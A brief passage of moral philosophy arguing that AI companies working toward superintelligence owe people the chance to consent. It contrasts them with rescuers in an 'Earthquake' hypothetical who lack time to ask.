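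On either account, a company that has asked nobody cannot defend itself merely by saying that everyone could rationally have agreed. It must also show that people had no right to be asked, or that there was no way to ask them. The rescuers in *Earthquake* may have no time to ask because the wreckage is collapsing around them, but AI companies have had time, since they have been working towards superintelligence for years.
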